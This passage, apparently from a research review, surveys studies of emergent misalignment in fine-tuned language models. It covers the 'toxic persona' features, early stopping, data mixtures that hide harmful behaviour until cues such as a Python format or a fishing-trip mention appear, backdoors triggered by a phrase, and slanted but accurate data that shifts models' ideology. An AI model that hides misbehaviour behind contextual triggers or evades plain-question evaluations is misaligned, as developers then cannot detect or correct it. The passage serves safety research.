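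There is good evidence that something like a character is involved in this misalignment. Wang and colleagues separated GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and looked for those that became more active after training on bad advice. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed them. Strengthening it did not increase factual errors, but strengthening a feature linked to sarcasm and satire did, so a single persona probably doesn't explain all the bad answers.

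These characters seem to come from pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text connected to such features in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Nadaf looked for the character before any harmful fine-tuning. He had a model process the same responses twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this difference during fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the difference to the original model produced harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the examples, so it may have prevented more than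 a change of character. The experiment also used only one model.

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and remain helpful otherwise. In 2026 Soligo and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the broad one. They found the broad solution more stable and better at reducing the training loss, and it had more influence on how the model predicts pretraining text, according to *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026). Soligo and colleagues produced the narrow solution by adding a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, so it tends to find the broad solution.

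Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, instead tried changing the learning schedule to reach a narrow solution. They found no strong case in which a model learned the examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This supports the same conclusion, though other schedules might still work.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the character explanation. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test questions was to the fine-tuning examples. The further away a question was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This pattern was not consistent in models that they simply told to be evil. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content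 reduced misalignment by about half.

This is strong evidence against a complete switch to an evil character, because that should affect questions unlike the training data as much as questions close to it. It doesn't rule out a character that appears mainly in contexts resembling the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues think models learn such "conditional personas". In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for such broad effects as contested.

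### Stopping the training early

If a model learns the task before it starts to misbehave, a developer can stop training in between. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their open models throughout fine-tuning. For each run that ended in misalignment, they looked for the latest copy that behaved no worse, statistically, than a model trained on secure code. Across the seven such runs, these copies had learned 93% of the task on average, and five had learned at least 90%.

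OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared.

Truthfulness fell significantly in 13 runs, whereas only seven runs produced broadly misaligned models. Early stopping prevented the loss of truthfulness in 11 of the 13, with almost no reduction in task performance. In the other two, the model became less truthful before it had finished learning the task, and the last copy of one Llama model saved before the drop had learned none of the task.

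Early stopping also failed to prevent misalignment in models fine-tuned to give reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task, and none could retain 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. This is hardly surprising, since the task was to give advice that endangers people and the test for misalignment includes questions about human safety.

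A copy that passes these tests may still have a problem. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, a version of Qwen3-235B whose training was stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Good data can hide the problem

Developers can also mix good examples with the bad ones. Dubiński and colleagues combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions plainly, and also with instructions to fill in a template and write the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the coding examples.

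| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Harmful answers, plain questions | Harmful answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, reducing the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% made little difference when the questions resembled that code. A developer who asked only plain questions would miss this and conclude that the mixture had solved the problem. The ordinary conversations seem to have taught the models to behave well on plain questions without changing much about how they behaved around code. The backdoors planted with 250 documents also stayed hidden until a prompt contained the right phrase, but in this case nobody had chosen the trigger.

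The cue can also be a topic. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to the plain questions, and its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of answers were harmful.

Even the teaching control showed this weakness in GPT-4.1. After training on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, the model behaved well on plain questions but gave harmful answers 7.1% of the time when the questions also mentioned preparing a class. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

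Adding good data after the bad data works much better than mixing the two. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to plain questions, and only 0.41% of its answers in the Python format were harmful. Wang and colleagues reduced harmful answers to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code, though they did not test prompts that resembled the insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such quick recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to remove the misalignment at once, but largely because the good and bad responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again.

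Another remedy is to include an instruction in the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, under an instruction to answer trivia incorrectly but be truthful and helpful about everything else. When they later repeated the instruction and asked the eight unrelated questions, 21.6% of the answers were harmful if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

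### Accurate examples with a slant

The training examples need not be harmful or even false. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers about subjects such as economics, music and food safety. Most of the answers were factually defensible but took a consistent stance. All the sets passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

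The stances spread to subjects outside the training data. Models trained on right-leaning economics moved right on criminal justice and the environment, and those trained on left-leaning economics moved left. The researchers also asked leading questions meant to bring out extreme views, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Fine-tuning set | Examples | Extremity, right-wing questions | Extremity, left-wing questions |
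|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Each economics set made the answers more extreme in both directions, so the models had not simply adopted one side's views. They may also have become more willing to go along with a leading question. A set of 100 answers favouring country music had a larger effect, raising the score on the right-wing questions to 0.65.

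Two other sets are more relevant to false output. One contained 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the tone of a wellness magazine. The other contained 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, in which every claim had research support but the writer had emphasised the favourable claims. On prompts from users with dangerous delusions, the original model scored 0.74 for pushing back. The score fell to 0.58 after training on the food-safety answers and 0.59 after training on the marketing copy. It fell to 0.10 after training on false food-safety answers. Checking every claim for accuracy would not have prevented the two smaller declines.

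Putting five of the training examples in a prompt shifted the original GPT-4.1's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning did, but by less. This test takes little compute, so a developer could use it as a warning before training, although it would underestimate the most extreme answers.
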